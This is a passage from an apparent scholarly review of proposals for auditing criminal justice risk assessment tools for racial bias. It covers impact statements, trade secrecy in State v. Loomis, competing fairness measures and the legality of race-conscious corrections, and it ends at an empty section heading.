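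For software, the alternatives include rival products and versions of the same product that predict a different event, use fewer inputs or learn from better data. Selbst also wants designers to try technical methods that shrink a racial gap by adjusting the data or the output, and to report any loss of quality. For each version, the department would explain the design choices and measure its effectiveness and disparate impact. It would not have to explain why a gap arises, which may be impossible with a complex model. A challenger in a disparate impact case could then use the published comparison instead of building a substitute tool. Because the possible versions are endless, courts would have to decide which ones a department could reasonably skip. Selbst accepts that this means lawsuits, and thinks departments would write skimpy statements without the threat of them.

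Considering the option of doing nothing means comparing the tool with the decisions officers already make, which may also be discriminatory. Selbst insists that the study come before any spending, because once an official has committed the money, abandoning the project means admitting waste, and the discussion shifts from whether to use the tool to how to use it.

Measures to reduce harm could include responses other than arrest. A good example, according to Selbst, is Chicago's original plan to offer social services to people on its Strategic Subjects List. But the police used the list to choose people for closer surveillance, so a promise in an impact statement would need some means of enforcement.

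The public would comment first on what the department should study and then on the draft statement, and the final statement would have to respond to opposing views. Selbst hopes the first round of comments would expose choices that engineers make without noticing, such as which of the conflicting fairness measures to equalise. The department would still make that choice but would have to defend it publicly.

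Under NEPA, an agency can document serious harm and go ahead anyway. Selbst would let judges go further than they can under NEPA and examine whether a police department had given real weight to discrimination. He would not let them replace the department's choice with their own, partly because there is no agreed standard of fairness for them to apply. He also doubts that judges, who defer heavily to the police, would use even this power often.

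The environmental model has weakened since he wrote. In 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality rescinded the regulations he borrowed from, and the Supreme Court, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, told judges to give agencies substantial deference when reviewing environmental impact statements. A state legislature could still adopt the older design, but it would be wise to write the requirements and the standard of review into the statute.

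### Cost, weak results and changing software

Selbst expects critics to object to the cost, since the most common type of US police agency is a small-town department with ten or fewer officers. He replies that some expense usefully discourages departments from adopting technology merely because it is cheap, as many did with surplus military equipment. He adds that very small towns have little need for predictive policing and that states could share the cost. The point about need works for patrol software but less well for risk assessment tools, because even a rural county with few officers has to hold bail hearings.

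He also suggests that a police department could skip the full impact statement if its software passed a standard set of tests, much as NEPA lets an agency stop after a short assessment if it finds no significant impact. But because the fairness measures conflict, whoever writes the tests would decide which tools escape further study, and vendors would have a strong incentive to design for the chosen measure.

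Another objection is that impact statements achieve little. Selbst attributes much of this to weak imitations. Several states require racial impact statements for changes to sentencing law, but these can be only a few pages long and often describe a plan that is already moving forward. They also lack the alternatives and public comment that he considers essential. But full environmental assessments have also missed racial harms. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), a report from the AI Now Institute in New York, describes a highway project in Corpus Christi, Texas, whose assessment did not anticipate that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood. The residents later reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with the Federal Highway Administration.

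Selbst adds that the successes may be invisible, since a department that dislikes its early findings might drop or redesign the tool before publishing anything. Some environmental law scholars believe NEPA works this way. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a department dropped a purchase because of racial disparity or its budget.

Selbst's reply is weakest on the objection that an impact statement is static. A study done before adoption can test a tool on old records, but it cannot show how officers will respond to the forecasts or what the vendor's next update will change. NEPA does not require agencies to check their predictions later. Selbst mentions possible additions, including mandatory monitoring, liability for inaccurate predictions, and automatic loss of funding if a tool misses its targets, but he does not choose among them.

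### Outside researchers and repeated review

Reisman and colleagues propose a framework that applies to all public agencies and covers tools already in use as well as proposed ones. An agency would first publish its definition of an "automated decision system", which should include the people who enter the data and act on the output. It would then disclose each system, assess its effects and invite comment. It would repeat the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years, but a brief update would be enough if little had changed.

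These duties would apply no matter how an agency acquired the software. The data analysis company Palantir gave its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made the deal less visible to the city council than a normal purchase would have been. After a journalist revealed the arrangement in 2018, the mayor's office let the contract expire.

Both proposals rely on the agency to assess a tool it probably wants to use. AI Now's main safeguard is to give outside researchers access soon after deployment, for example within six months. The agency would keep a public log of who had access and why. Affected communities could suggest researchers and help choose the questions, and the researchers would publish their findings.

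Reisman and colleagues worry that researchers would do the government's work unpaid and that in-house auditors might adopt their employer's interests. Their suggested remedies include public money for outside auditors and an independent oversight body, such as an inspector general's office. The oversight body seems safer if it has its own budget and can demand records, because a department that negotiates access with each researcher can favour sympathetic ones, even if it keeps a public log.

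The framework also gives the public a period to challenge an assessment. People could go to an oversight body or a court if an agency concealed a system, accepted an overbroad secrecy claim or overlooked a serious harm. A successful challenge could stop the agency from using the tool. Each renewal opens a new challenge period, so people can use evidence that emerges after adoption.

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies police technology, proposes annual public "surveillance summits" in *The Rise of Big Data Policing* (2017). Police leaders would defend a tool's data and effects and explain how they had tested it. This would be much cheaper than a full impact statement, but a chief could give vague answers, and nobody would have to study the alternatives. Ferguson also wants police to use data analysis on their own officers, a proposal Eaglin (2023) highlights when summarising Ferguson's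 book in *Racializing Algorithms*.

Christopher Slobogin, another law professor, would require police to use public notice and comment when adopting large programmes, as other government agencies do when they write rules. Courts usually apply the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures, to one search or stop at a time, and he thinks it controls department-wide practices poorly. He is more optimistic than most critics about risk assessment tools. His *Just Algorithms* (2021) argues that well-validated tools could reduce incarceration, and he would require officials to follow their results to restrain the "human urge to incapacitate". Any error in the validation would then do more damage, because a judge who noticed it would have less freedom to depart from the score.

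### What an auditor needs to see

All of these arrangements require the right records. In one University of Maryland project, students requested records on risk assessment tools from all fifty states. The replies varied so much that the students could hardly compare them, and some officials had to ask what a criminal justice algorithm was. A full racial equity audit needs six kinds of information.

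| Information | What an auditor can learn from it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Errors in a person's record, and stand-ins for race such as neighbourhood | The agency that completes the assessment |
| Weights | Which inputs produce a gap, and what removing one would do | The vendor, unless the formula is public |
| Scores | Flag rates for each group | The agency or court |
| Decisions | Whether officials follow the score, and whom they detain | The court or agency |
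| Outcomes | False positive rates, precision and calibration | Courts and police |
| Race | Any comparison between racial groups | Courts and police, often with errors |

Usually, the vendor owns only the weights. An auditor who has each person's score, outcome and race can compare error rates without the weights, as the news organisation ProPublica did in 2016 when it tested COMPAS with records from a Florida county. With the inputs and outcomes, an auditor can also build a rival tool and check whether its racial gap is smaller. To explain why the original tool produces its gap, an auditor needs either the weights or permission to run the software repeatedly, changing one input at a time.

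Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, searched US law for fairness rules on these tools and found the most detailed rules in California's pretrial statute. It calls for information on risk levels and release decisions by race, on accuracy by race, and on the weight given to each item. Published totals are useful, but an outsider cannot use them to try a different cut-off or to check whether similar defendants of different races receive similar scores.

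Nguyen and colleagues found no statute that required this last comparison, although the Supreme Court has long described equal protection as treating similarly situated people alike. They propose a framework for deciding which checks matter most for each personal trait, based on how strictly courts review government decisions that use it. Courts are strictest about race, less strict about sex and least strict about age. The more scrutiny a trait deserves, the stronger the case for excluding it from the inputs, equalising results across groups, and ignoring it when judging whether two defendants are alike. They acknowledge that their ranking of these three demands still needs testing. An auditor concerned with race would already rank race first, so the framework is more helpful for disputed traits such as age. It also implies that researchers auditing for racial equity need individual records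 under privacy safeguards.

### Trade secrets and *State v. Loomis*

Private companies supply most of the risk assessment tools that states use, and some claim their formulas as trade secrets. In *State v. Loomis*, the court accommodated such a claim. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis received a report that included high COMPAS scores, but the company that made COMPAS would not reveal how it weighted the answers to its questions. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the company had calculated it.

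The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers in his report, which came from public records and what he had told the assessor. The court also required written warnings to judges, including one that the company's secrecy hides how the tool weighs its factors. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

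Checking the answers can reveal a mistake about one person, but not whether the formula gives too much weight to arrests in heavily policed neighbourhoods. The warning alerts judges to that gap in their knowledge but gives them no way to fill it. Even the complete formula would not have let Loomis measure a racial disparity, because he would also have needed other defendants' records. Reisman and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation of one street stop in New York would not have revealed the overall racial pattern. A defendant's right to see the formula and an auditor's access to the data therefore cannot replace each other.

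A federal court in New York allowed more access in *Flores v. Stanford* (2021). People serving life sentences for crimes they committed as minors were challenging their parole denials, and alleged that COMPAS penalised them for their youth. The court let their expert, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, inspect the data behind the tool under strict confidentiality rules. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such access depends on a judge's order and a trial's timetable. It can help the plaintiffs, but the public may learn very little from it.

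The proposals handle trade secrecy in different ways. Selbst thinks an impact statement can explain a department's choices without publishing the formula, and that auditors can test the software from outside or work as trusted third parties. If that is not enough, a legislature could override trade secrecy or require vendors to permit audits as a condition of sale. Reisman and colleagues would have agencies use contracts in which vendors waive secrecy over validation results and tests for disparate impact. They argue that a vendor has no good claim to secrecy over a tool's existence, its purpose or the agency's own assessment. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, whom Nguyen and colleagues cite, focuses on the defendant. She would deny vendors a special trade secret privilege in criminal cases and rely on narrow disclosure under protective orders.

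A condition of sale is probably the easiest of these to defend. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property that the government must pay for if it takes it. But the Court found no taking where the company had submitted its data knowing that the government might disclose them. A vendor that accepts an audit clause is in much the same position, whereas a law exposing formulas that the state had promised to keep secret could lead to claims for compensation. The clause would not cover existing contracts until they came up for renewal.

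Rudin and the law professor Brandon Garrett go further in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), arguing that criminal justice agencies should use models people can understand. Auditors would then have far less to uncover, but they would still be needed, because an open formula can produce a large racial gap.

### Whether audits lend legitimacy to bad tools

All these proposals assume that better information will lead to better decisions. Selbst acknowledges a moral objection to his statement, which would have a police department weigh discrimination against other policing goals. Some people think it wrong to trade the two at all. Others fear that the department will give too little weight to harms that are hard to quantify, or that the people deciding will not be the ones who suffer. Selbst replies that the law constantly balances values with no common unit, and that refusing to measure discrimination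 means treating it as something to eradicate but never merely reduce. This answers the first objection well but does much less to address the last, because a police department would still decide how much harm its residents should accept.

Ngozi Okidegbe, a law professor at Boston University, bases her criticism on that imbalance of power. Her *Discredited Data* (2022) argues that pretrial tools produce unequal results partly because developers build them entirely from the records of police, pretrial agencies and courts. Developers may ask judges what would help them but are much less likely to consult incarcerated people, according to Route Fifty's *Criminal Justice Algorithms Still Discriminate* (2023). Okidegbe would have developers also draw on knowledge from the communities that these institutions affect most. Her criticism also applies to many audits, because an auditor who checks scores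 against arrest records relies on the same institutions.

Her *To Democratize Algorithms* (2023) warns that transparency and public debate can build trust in algorithms while distracting people from the inequalities those algorithms worsen. The paper is about public participation, but audits carry a similar danger. A department could publish equal precision figures, call its tool fair and continue the policing that produced the arrest records.

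As Eaglin explains in a 2021 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Okidegbe supports public involvement but objects to hearings and advisory boards that cannot decide whether to adopt a tool. She proposes bail reform commissions that could make that decision and oversee any tool they accepted. Their members would include Black people with direct experience of incarceration or crime, and the rules would have to stop technical experts from dominating.

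Research in other fields gives this approach some support. Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* reports that good public participation has improved projects and led agencies to reject proposals that communities opposed, but that badly designed participation can backfire. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* argues that open-government rules fall short when agencies use algorithms, and that disclosure duties should rest on community control rather than expert oversight. Selbst's two comment periods would meet only part of this demand, because the department could answer every comment and still buy the tool.

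Unlike both reformers and abolitionists, Eaglin argues in *Racializing Algorithms* that repairing tools and abolishing them can each leave in place the assumptions about race that made the tools seem necessary. In *Opening the Black Box* (2025), she adds that lawyers tend to examine one technology at a time, while activists see algorithms, electronic monitors and tasers as parts of the same system. *Aggregation at the Bottom*, a recent article in the *University of Colorado Law Review*, also criticizes "data-driven" reform for leaving out knowledge from people below those in power. These arguments give auditors more questions to ask, but they offer little guidance to a county that must soon decide whether to renew a contract.

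Defenders of auditing reply that a judge without a tool still predicts risk. Mayson expects such informal predictions to produce more racial disparity than algorithms, with less transparency and less chance of correction. Bernard Harcourt, a critic of prediction in criminal law, expects tools that rely on criminal history to worsen the racial imbalance in prisons. Both are forecasts, and the effect on racial disparity may well vary with the tool and the court.

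Researchers could still audit decisions if a tool were abolished. They have found racial patterns in death sentences and police stops that involved no algorithm. But they cannot rerun a judge's reasoning with one fact changed, as they can with software, and few agencies publish regular studies of unaided decisions. Because Selbst's statement includes the option of doing nothing, it would at least make a department examine its existing practice before replacing it. A legislature could combine the two ideas by having a commission like Okidegbe's order the study and make the final decision. Okidegbe expects resistance to such commissions from judges, algorithm designers and some of the communities the commissions are meant to serve. Those communities may object to any tool that bases sentences on group statistics.

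## Scholars' proposals on what an audit should measure

Anyone designing an audit has to choose what it will measure. By one count, computer scientists have proposed 21 definitions of fairness for algorithms, and the main ones conflict whenever base rates differ between groups. Legal scholars have tried to settle the choice by working out what harm an audit should detect. Huq gives the most detailed answer. He thinks an auditor should compare the harm a tool does to Black people with the benefits it brings them, because the standard measures fail to capture what matters.

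### Why Huq sets false positives aside

Huq narrows the list to four measures an auditor could check: equal flag rates, a single risk threshold, equal precision or equal false positive rates. To keep the comparison simple, he assumes the data behind the scores are accurate, which favors the tools.

Huq bases his choice on why race matters in criminal justice. For him, the main wrong is that policing and punishment help keep Black Americans in a lower social position, which can happen even if no official is prejudiced. Much of the harm falls on relatives and neighbours, effects he calls spillovers. One in four Black children experiences a parent's incarceration. Research he cites associates the incarceration of Black parents with a 49% increase in infant mortality, with no similar increase among white families. The law professor Randall Kennedy describes a "racial tax" on Black men who have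 had no contact with the system, because police and other citizens treat them as likely criminals.

Huq then gives four reasons why neither precision nor the false positive rate can measure this harm. One is that a judge at a bail hearing cannot tell which flagged defendants would have stayed out of trouble, and Huq doubts that a decision is unfair because it ignores a fact nobody had. This is a good reason not to blame the judge, but it applies less to an audit, because auditors work afterwards, when many of the outcomes are known. Doctors judge a medical test by its false positive rate even though they cannot tell which of today's results are false.

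He also notes that the law allows many mistakes. A police officer may stop someone on reasonable suspicion, a much lower standard than the probable cause needed for an arrest, and federal bail law leaves substantial room for error. Since so many mistaken stops and detentions are lawful, he doubts there are legal grounds to object when they are distributed slightly unevenly. But a legal system can allow a burden in general and still restrict how it is distributed. For example, employers may lawfully reject most applicants, but those rejections are still subject to review for racial disparities under employment law.

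His third reason is that differences in risk produce unequal error rates even under a single threshold. Huq borrows an example from statistical research on police searches. Suppose officers search everyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. Some people of each race have a 1% chance, and the rest have a 75% chance if they are white and a 50% chance if they are Black. Officers find nothing in a quarter of their searches of white people and half of their searches of Black people, although they apply the same rule to both. A critic who wants equal error rates must therefore explain why unequal error rates are worse than unequal thresholds.

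Huq's main reason is that correct flags also do harm. A child whose parent is jailed loses that parent whether or not the parent would have committed another crime. An audit that counts only mistaken detentions leaves out this harm. Huq would count the harm from every detention and separately credit the tool for preventing crimes.

Equal flag rates come closer to measuring the total burden, but Huq also rejects them as the main test. They show only whether Black people bear a greater burden than white people, and they ignore any protection from crime that Black people receive in return. He would still treat a gap as evidence that something may be wrong.

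The philosopher Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Computer scientists describe a trade-off between equal false positive rates and calibration. Long points out that they are assuming both measures capture something important, an assumption philosophers had not examined.

### The net-burden test

Under Huq's own test, a tool raises a racial equity concern if it harms Black people as a group more than it benefits them. The harms include jail time, lost income and spillovers. The benefits are the prevented crimes, most of which he assumes would have had Black victims. He sees a distant resemblance between this test and the philosopher John Rawls's principle that differences in wealth should benefit the worst off. A county could not pass the test by showing that its judges did more harm before they had the tool,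 because Huq thinks past injustice cannot justify a smaller injustice now.

In an invented example, a county uses a tool to predict minor offences and detains everyone whose risk is at least 30%. Each prevented offence benefits the community by 10 units. Each detention harms the detained person by 3 units, and spillovers add another 3 units of harm if that person is Black and 1 if the person is white. The county detains 100 Black defendants.

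| Risk | People detained | Offences prevented | Benefit | Direct cost | Spillovers | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 40 | 14 | 140 | 120 | 120 | −100 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 200 | 120 | 120 | −40 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 160 | 60 | 60 | +40 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 500 | 300 | 300 | −100 |

Black residents would gain 200 units from the policy without the spillovers, but they lose 100 once the spillovers are included. The calculation treats every detention as equally harmful, even though half the people detained would not have reoffended.

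A group total can hide a badly placed cut-off. If the county detained only people with a risk of at least 50%, Black residents would lose 40 units and gain 40, for a net effect of zero. Detaining the people at 50% would still do more harm than good. Huq therefore focuses on the marginal detention, that of the lowest-risk person detained, and would raise the cut-off until that detention does at least as much good as harm.

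The break-even risk is the full cost of a detention divided by the benefit of preventing one offence. It is (3 + 3) / 10, or 60%, for Black defendants and (3 + 1) / 10, or 40%, for white defendants. The county would therefore detain a white defendant with a 50% risk but release a Black defendant with the same risk. Huq compares using different thresholds to affirmative action but thinks the case for it is stronger, partly because the higher threshold also serves efficiency. In this example, detaining a Black defendant whose risk is below 60% leaves the community as a whole worse off.

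If the tool predicts serious violence, and preventing one such crime is worth 500 units, the break-even risks fall to 1.2% for Black defendants and 0.8% for white defendants, a difference of 0.4 percentage points. Huq concludes that one threshold is enough for crimes such as murder, sexual assault and armed robbery, because the spillovers are tiny compared with the harm of the crime. For public order offences and other lesser crimes, he thinks the spillovers may be about as large as the direct costs and benefits, so Black people may need a higher threshold.

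The arithmetic supports this division less firmly than it seems to. In both versions of the example, the threshold for Black defendants is one and a half times the threshold for white defendants, because the harm of the crime cancels out of the ratio. The ratio approaches one only if the racial difference in spillovers is small compared with the other costs of detention. Huq asserts that spillovers are minor for serious crime, but he does not compare them with the cost of jail. Even a gap of a fraction of a percentage point between the thresholds could matter if many defendants had risks close to them.

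Huq would first reduce the overall number of stops and detentions, rather than start with separate thresholds, because he suspects that governments overestimate their benefits and underestimate their costs. He cites an estimate that returning incarceration from its 2009 level to its 1984 level, and spending the savings on police, would prevent about 130,000 violent crimes a year.

### What the test needs and assumes

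Nobody has the spillover data that the test requires. Existing risk assessment tools estimate the chance of a new crime but not the harms of detention, and governments rarely collect such figures. In the invented example, the loss of 100 units would become a gain of 100 if spillovers for Black defendants were 1 unit instead of 3. Huq admits that collecting the data would be a massive task, but he argues that officials should not use their ignorance as an excuse, since failing to count these harms has helped the harms persist.

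Existing research cannot easily fill the gap. A study of families with a parent in prison may not show much about the effect of three days in jail, and an association between incarceration and infant mortality does not establish how much of the increase incarceration caused. The benefits of detention are also uncertain. One study that Mayson cites found that detaining people before trial made them more likely to face new charges within 18 months. If so, counting only the offences that detention prevents while it lasts overstates its benefits.

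An auditor would also have to measure very different harms in the same units, and the method of valuing them could reverse the result. If the auditor priced jail by lost wages, detention would appear to cost white people more on average because they earn more, which would lower the Black threshold. Huq rejects this approach because it would use existing inequality to discount harm to Black people, but cost-benefit studies often value time by earnings.

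The test can also justify harsher treatment. Some Black politicians and police chiefs once supported disproportionate enforcement in Black neighbourhoods as a form of protection. Huq thinks the evidence has proved them wrong, but accepts that if they had been right, their argument would have justified a lower threshold for Black people.

Huq's other main assumption is that most crime occurs within racial groups, so the people who bear the spillovers also receive the protection. If three in ten of the prevented offences in the invented example would have had victims of other races, detaining the 20 highest-risk defendants would bring Black residents 112 units of benefit and 120 of harm, a net loss of 8, while everyone else would gain 48. Huq generally opposes burdening a disadvantaged minority to benefit society, but he expects such conflicts to be rare. The research he cites for his assumption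 about victims' race concerns violent crime. The assumption has less support for lesser crimes, some of which have no individual victim, yet he relies on it most for those crimes, in his case for separate thresholds.

A group total also does not show which members of the group bear the burden. Huq acknowledges that false positives may show how much of it falls on Black people who would not have offended. He considers this morally relevant but not a measure of racial equity. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, the economist Kasy (2024) shares Huq's interest in consequences but would have researchers study how automated decisions affect welfare both across and within groups. Kasy objects that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, instead of those of disadvantaged people.

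The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whose 2018 tutorial counted 21 definitions of fairness, is also sceptical of statistical tests. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, so an assessment must examine the organisation using the algorithm. It would therefore be a mistake to calculate a net burden from scores alone, since judges may ignore many of them.

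### The defence of accuracy and a common threshold

Sharad Goel, Ravi Shroff, Jennifer Skeem and Slobogin defend accurate prediction and a single threshold for people of every race. Huq arrives at the same rule for serious crime. He co-wrote an early version of the proof that a single threshold maximises immediate benefits, and he disagrees with the rule's other defenders only about the longer-run harms that the proof leaves out.

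The practical argument for a common threshold is that equalising error rates can increase violent crime and lead to the detention of low-risk people. Using Florida data, Corbett-Davies, Goel, Huq and colleagues estimated that equalising false positive rates while holding the number of detentions constant would increase violent crime by 7%. Mayson reports that 17% of the people detained under that policy would have been low-risk.

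*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, which Goel and Shroff co-wrote, divides formal definitions of fairness into those that limit racial gaps in a decision's effects and those that limit the influence of race on the decision. It argues that both kinds typically lead to policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that another available policy would do better on every goal the decision-maker cares about. This argument counts against both rigid bans on using race and rules that require equal results.

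The argument for a common threshold does not establish which goals a court should have, and such a threshold may not treat people alike if the scores are wrong. If unequal policing has inflated Black defendants' rearrest scores, a common threshold in effect holds them to a stricter standard. An auditor who accepts the argument therefore has to test the data as well as the threshold.

To check whether officials applied the same threshold to every group, an auditor should compare the outcomes of people just above the cut-off. This gets closer to the standard the officials used than comparing precision, which averages those people with others whose risk is much higher. In the search example, precision differed between groups even though the same rule applied to each.

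### Unequal errors as a warning

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that errors are relevant to fairness but does not define fairness as equal errors across groups. If a high score means the same thing for Black and white defendants, a judge knows what to believe about either. But the judge may still treat them unfairly, because fairness usually concerns what people do rather than what they believe. She therefore thinks that equal predictive accuracy, which the makers of COMPAS relied on, is poorly suited to measuring fair treatment.

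Hellman recommends comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, which is the number of people the tool wrongly flags for each person it misses. If the ratio is higher for Black people, the tool wrongly flags more Black defendants to avoid each miss. Hellman regards a difference between groups as an important reason to suspect unfairness, but not as unfairness in itself. Biased data could have caused it, or the tool could be compounding an earlier injustice. Huq mentions the same ratio but sets it aside because he is concerned with the burden of all detentions.

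An auditor has to specify whether the ratio of false positives to false negatives uses counts or rates, because Hellman's introduction describes it both ways and the two can give different results. In the worked example, the tool produces 200 false positives and 200 false negatives in group A, and 120 of each in group B. The ratio of counts is 1 in both groups, but the ratio of rates is 1 in A (40% divided by 40%) and 0.43 in B (about 17% divided by 40%), so only an audit using rates would flag a disparity.

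Forcing the ratio of false positives to false negatives to match across races could also widen other gaps. Mayson describes a study of juvenile records in which the statistician Richard Berk first trained a model only for accuracy and then adjusted it so that this ratio was equal for both races.

| Berk's model | Flag rate, white | Flag rate, Black | False positive rate, white | False positive rate, Black |
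|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only for accuracy | 17% | 33% | 16% | 28% |
| Adjusted for equal error ratios | 10% | 29% | 8% | 22% |

The adjustment lowered all four rates, but the gap in flag rates grew from 16 to 19 percentage points and the gap in false positive rates from 12 to 14. This fits Hellman's view that the ratio works better as a warning than as a target.

Hellman's preferred remedy is to make the tool more accurate overall, including by using race to decide which other facts it should count. For instance, unstable housing may predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people, so a tool that has data on race could count it only for white people. She argues that the law restricts this less than many designers assume.

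### Changing the response to risk

Mayson agrees with the defenders of a common threshold about measurement but not about what should follow from it. She sees prediction itself as the problem, whether a judge or an algorithm does it. Prediction relies on the future resembling the past, so accurate predictions reproduce past inequality. Changing the output to equalise errors hides that inequality without removing its causes.

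Mayson also argues that equal error rates can leave Black communities worse off. In the records Berk studied, 140 of every 1,000 Black juveniles had a new arrest for a violent crime, compared with 40 of every 1,000 white juveniles. She supposes that, in both groups, a tool wrongly flags 10% of those with no such arrest and misses 80% of those with one.

| Per 1,000 juveniles | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
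| Mistaken flags | 86 | 96 |
| Missed rearrests | 112 | 32 |
| Total errors | 198 | 128 |
| Rearrests correctly predicted | 28 | 8 |

The tool makes far more errors about Black juveniles even though both error rates are equal. Subtracting the correct predictions still leaves 170 against 120, so equal rates do not guarantee equal burdens. However, the totals are calculated as if a mistaken flag and a missed violent crime were equally harmful. Different weights would change the size of the gap, and an auditor would need to defend the weights chosen.

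Mayson would keep risk measurement as accurate as possible and change how officials use it. A high risk score estimates a probability and does not show that someone deserves blame. She proposes that officials usually respond to high scores by offering help with housing, work, treatment or transport, but still be able to detain people who pose an acute threat. If high scores brought help, a higher false positive rate among Black defendants would be much less worrying, and the more serious error might be missing someone who needed support.

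One of her examples is a federal re-entry court in Philadelphia, open to people leaving prison with a medium or high risk of violent reoffending. Over eleven years, 15% of its participants were arrested again or lost their parole, compared with 35.8% of similar people outside the programme. The result is encouraging, but participants may have differed from the others in ways the comparison did not account for. Audits should also check what services agencies actually provide, since Chicago failed to deliver the social services it had planned for people on its list.

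For the scores themselves, Mayson wants a single threshold and, as far as that allows, calibration by race. She also wants equal AUC across racial groups. AUC measures how well a tool ranks people, as the chance that a randomly chosen person with the predicted outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person without it. If a tool ranks one group less well, researchers should look for poor data or for inputs that mean different things in different groups. Some developers have found that past arrests and misdemeanour convictions are weaker predictors of future risk for Black people, which may reflect heavier policing.

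She points out that her position can be combined with Huq's, because she is concerned with measuring risk and he with allocating coercion. An auditor could require well-calibrated scores and still find that jailing people based on them imposes a net burden. An audit would need different figures for each position, and much of the data for Huq's does not yet exist.

| Position | What the auditor would report | Data needed |
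|---|---|---|
| Huq | Net gain or loss to Black people from all detentions, and from those just above the cut-off | Risk, detentions, crimes prevented, victims' race, direct costs, and spillovers by race |
| Goel, Shroff, Skeem and Slobogin | The risk at which officials detain members of each group, with calibration by race | Scores, decisions, outcomes and race |
| Hellman | Ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group, stating whether it uses counts or rates | Flags, outcomes and race, plus evidence about bias in the records |
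| Mayson | Threshold, calibration and AUC by race, and the share of high scorers who receive help or restraint | Scores, reliable data on serious crime, race, and records of services and detention |

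## Whether race may lawfully be used to audit and correct a tool

A judge who applied Huq's separate thresholds would need to know each defendant's race before deciding whom to detain. An auditor comparing false positive rates needs the same information, but only to tally results by race afterwards. US law treats these uses of race very differently. When a government classifies people by race to treat them differently, courts apply strict scrutiny, which few policies survive. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the classification is narrowly tailored to serve it. Much of the legal argument about audits concerns when an agency's use of race becomes a classification of this kind.

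| Act | Example | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Recording race | A court stores each defendant's race with the case file | Lawful |
| Measuring a gap | An auditor compares flag rates for Black and white defendants | Lawful |
| Choosing among tools because of the gap | A county switches to a tool that predicts as well with a smaller gap | Probably lawful for future cases, but contested |
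| Using different thresholds or weights | A court detains white defendants at 40% risk and Black defendants at 60% | Subject to strict scrutiny and unlikely to survive |

### Recording race and measuring a gap

Governments often record race without facing strict scrutiny. In *Morales v. Daley* (2000), a federal court in Texas upheld the census questions on race, distinguishing the collection of demographic information from the use of race to make decisions. Comparing a tool's flag rates by race should be permissible under that distinction, because it changes nobody's score. Some laws would be hard to obey without such a comparison. New York's 2019 bail reform, for instance, requires pretrial risk tools to be free of racial bias.

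In its December 2025 rule, the Department of Justice objected that the threat of liability pushes agencies to consider race, because without an impact analysis an agency may not know that it is at risk. The department also called the usual racial categories arbitrary.

The rule offers little evidence for the argument about pressure, which is a prediction about how agencies behave. The rule's only concrete example is a legal-services grant programme that named the racial groups it was meant to serve, which has little to do with how an agency responds to an audit. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the Office of Legal Counsel's concession that refusing an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative can be evidence of discriminatory intent. An agency can reliably avoid that inference only by measuring racial effects and acting on the results.

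### Changing a tool after an audit

Whether an agency may act on an audit's results depends largely on how one reads *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven discarded the results of its firefighter promotion exams. The city had announced the format and given candidates three months to study. Minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates, and under the city's rules nearly every promotion would have gone to a white firefighter. The Supreme Court held that the city could lawfully discard the results only if it had a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose a disparate impact suit.

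Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues (2017) argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that an agency that runs an algorithm, finds a disparate impact and corrects the results will face the test the Court applied to New Haven, and perhaps strict scrutiny too. They therefore urged designers to build in fairness from the start. The Court did not object to an employer considering race while designing a test, before anyone took it.

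Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that they had misread the decision. New Haven's mistake was to take something from identifiable people who had relied on the announced rules, such as Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia and had hired someone to record the study materials for him. A job applicant screened by an opaque algorithm has no comparable reason to expect the formula to stay the same. Kim also argues that the broader reading leads to an absurd result, because an employer who could change its hiring criteria for almost any reason would lose that freedom as soon as it learned that the criteria were excluding minority applicants.

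Two later cases support Kim. In *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), a white officer had the top score on a promotion exam, but the city replaced the exam before filling the new vacancy. A federal appeals court rejected his claim and said he would have lost even if the city had partly wanted more racially balanced results. In *Carroll v. City of Mount Vernon* (2010), a white firefighter was near the top of a list that expired while city lawyers reviewed complaints from minority firefighters. The trial court ruled that employers should be able to examine their own practices without fear that doing so would break the law.

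Kroll and colleagues' argument is strongest when an agency changes decisions it has already made, and weaker when it changes only the formula for later ones. Their paper alternates between these situations. A county that adopted a new formula for next year's defendants would resemble Buffalo. A county that reopened last month's detentions and released just enough Black defendants to close the gap would resemble New Haven. But all three cases concern jobs and mainly interpret Title VII, so they only suggest how a court would apply the Constitution to bail.

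The disagreement matters because good design cannot prevent every gap, and some problems will become visible only once a tool is in use. Kroll and colleagues suggest, for example, that a system could sometimes ignore its predictions at random and learn from what happens. But as Kim points out, judges or parole boards would then have to release some people at random, and the new data would still reflect any bias in how officials measure the outcome.

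### What remains after a designer removes race

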